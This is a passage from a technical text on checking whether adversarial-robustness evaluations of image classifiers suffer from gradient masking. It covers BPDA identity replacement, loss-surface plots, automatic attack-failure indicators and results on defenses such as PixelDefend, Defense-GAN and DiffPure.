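With Hyperprior, the attack that used the compressor's own gradient was the weakest of the four, which is strong evidence of masking. The same attack was the strongest with CRDR, but at 16/255 it left 13.93% accuracy, while the U-Net attack left 7.98%. The U-Net attack used 100 steps and the other only 10, so the difference may not be a sign of masking. Neither compressor is a loop in these tests, but the same comparison also works for loops.

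If a gradient-free or transferred attack beats the direct one, the direct attack has failed. If it does worse, we learn little. Random sampling is especially weak in high dimensions. Suppose every perturbation of a certain length succeeds if it points within 84 degrees of the best direction. In 3,072 dimensions, only about one random direction in 300 million does, so 100,000 random samples would include no such direction more than 99.9% of the time. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes gradient masking in a fully differentiable model and warns that gradient-free attacks can also be weak against randomized ensembles that mask gradients.

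### Plotting the loss surface

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss of Ensemble Everything Everywhere over a two-dimensional slice of the input space:

$$L(x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2)$$

The direction $d_1$ points toward a known adversarial example, and $d_2$ is a random direction perpendicular to it. The plot was full of tall spikes, which trap an attack that follows the gradient. With the defense's randomness fixed, the surface became much smoother but still had a large local minimum. Averaging over many random draws instead gave a stable overall shape with small spikes. Most of the spikes therefore came from the randomness.

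The plots suggested a better attack. When calculating the perturbation, it replaced CrossMax, the defense's rule for combining predictions, with a simple average, and it averaged gradients over many random draws. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255. From PGD onward, each row builds on the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
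| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues also ran an existing unit test for attacks. It retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The original evaluation's attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the defense was robust. This test may be impossible to set up for a strongly contracting loop, because no readout can separate two images that end in the same state.

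Attacks can have errors too. An earlier version of the same evaluation ran several attack stages in a row and measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some perturbations were much larger than allowed. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

A grid of 50 × 50 points takes 2,500 runs of the defense, or 250,000 if each point is an average over 100 draws. Unlike the spiky surface, the surface of a contracting loop may have flat areas separated by steep walls. In the one-variable loop with 50 steps, the wall at the decision boundary is so narrow that it would look like a jump on most grids. A flat plot around one image cannot rule out adversarial examples in the other 3,070 dimensions.

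### Replacing the loop's derivative with the identity

If BPDA with the identity beats an attack that uses the full gradient, the loop's derivative was the obstacle.

PixelDefend (2018) uses a generative model to search for a highly probable image within a small distance of the input. The paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. It dismissed attacks through the whole defense on the grounds that the gradients vanish and take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend's derivative with the identity, which reduced the accuracy to 9%. When they also skipped PixelDefend in the forward pass, the attack was completely ineffective. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

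Defense-GAN projects each input onto the outputs of its generative model by searching for a match, and this step has a different weakness. Athalye and colleagues found images of handwritten digits that the generator can produce and that look almost the same as a clean image, but that the classifier labels differently. A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, so it would offer no protection. They searched for these images over the generator's inputs, so they didn't have to differentiate the projection loop.

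The real Defense-GAN projects imperfectly, and its errors disrupted many of these images. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45%. The remaining 55% accuracy may therefore be due more to the projection's poorly converged search than to the idea behind the defense.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied why the identity works poorly on diffusion purifiers. They calculated perturbations of up to 4/255 through a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and tried them on other purifiers. The table gives the share of images that each defended classifier mislabeled.

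| Purifier | Identity derivative | Real derivative of the three-step purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| SSNI, a diffusion purifier | 64.0% | 91.2% |

DiffPure mislabeled about 5% of the clean images, so the identity attack added only about 11 points of error. Wang and colleagues explain that filters and JPEG leave a clean image nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers alter it substantially, which makes the identity a poor substitute for the purifier's derivative. They support this with maps of how each purifier changes a clean image. But the identity attack worked better on SSNI than on JPEG, so distance from the identity cannot be the whole explanation.

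If the identity attack fails, as it largely did on DiffPure, the defense may still be easy to break. The result also depends on which operations the identity replaces. Hou and colleagues used it only for soft-thresholding, which sets small entries of the code to zero. Accuracy at 8/255 barely changed, from 53.29% to 53.20%. This suggests that soft-thresholding does not mask the gradient, but the attack still differentiated through the rest of each loop.

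### Automatic warnings

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into automatic tests.

| Indicator | Condition | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is exactly zero or its calculation gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average over 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over random draws |
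| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps bring at least 1% of the attack's total progress | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the model used to calculate it but not the defense | Include the whole defense in the attack |
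| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | A different loss |

They recommend checking the first two on a small random sample before running the full attack, the next three after it finishes, and the last one if the attack still fails without an explanation. Silent success was common, affecting the PGD implementations in four widely used attack libraries.

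Several of these tests can fail to detect a contracting loop. The first two indicators do not respond, because a gradient of $10^{-12}$ with the wrong signs is still nonzero and the loss hardly changes within 0.001 of the image. The fourth is undefined if the loss does not change during the attack, because it divides zero by zero. The test without a limit is more likely to reveal the problem.

AutoAttack has had automatic checks since September 2021, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. They warn when the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, such as for randomized defenses and models with zero gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* points out that the warnings are easy to miss and that AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses contains only gradient attacks. That version therefore can't show that a gradient-free attack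 works better.

### Reading the results together

| Pattern | Likely reading | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm falls geometrically with $K$ while black-box accuracy is unchanged | The extra steps shrink the gradient without adding protection | Calculate the gradient through fewer steps |
| Gradient norm falls with $K$ and accuracy rises under every attack | The extra steps may remove part of the perturbation | Measure the compression rate along successful attacks |
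| Finite differences disagree with the automatic gradient at every step size | The gradient belongs to a different function | Differentiate directly through the solver's steps |
| Float64 gradients lower the accuracy | Rounding weakened the attack | Rescale the gradient at each step |
| Accuracy stays above chance at 128/255 | The attack is failing | Change the loss or the source of the gradient |
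| Random vectors work as well as the real gradient | The gradient contains almost no useful information | Use a substitute network or a gradient-free attack |
| Identity replacement beats the full gradient | The loop's derivative was the obstacle | Try closer approximations of the loop |
| Identity replacement fails but the full gradient works | The loop is far from the identity | Keep using the full gradient |
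| The largest exponent is positive and averaging over noise helps only a little | Chaos, real protection from randomness, or both | Use more draws and compare with fixed noise |
| Gradients are tiny and all attacks fail | Real protection or several weak attacks | Look for a certificate |

The last two patterns remain ambiguous even after many tests. In a chaotic loop, a reliable average may require more random draws than is feasible. When gradients are tiny, gradient-free attacks are the natural alternative, but they can be far too weak. On DiffPure, for example, accuracy was about 36 points higher under Square Attack than under the gradient-based *DiffAttack*. Without *DiffAttack*, Square Attack's failure could have seemed to confirm that the defense was robust.

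The second pattern is also less conclusive than it looks, because attacks that all use the same long loop to calculate or select perturbations may all get weaker as $K$ grows. Perturbations calculated on a shorter version of the loop help here, provided they work on that version.

Passing every check proves only that the evaluation avoids these known failures. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find errors in a program but cannot show that none remain. A single adversarial example shows that the model is not robust on that image, but if a search finds none, a better search still might. Proving robustness requires a bound that covers every allowed perturbation, such as a margin certificate.
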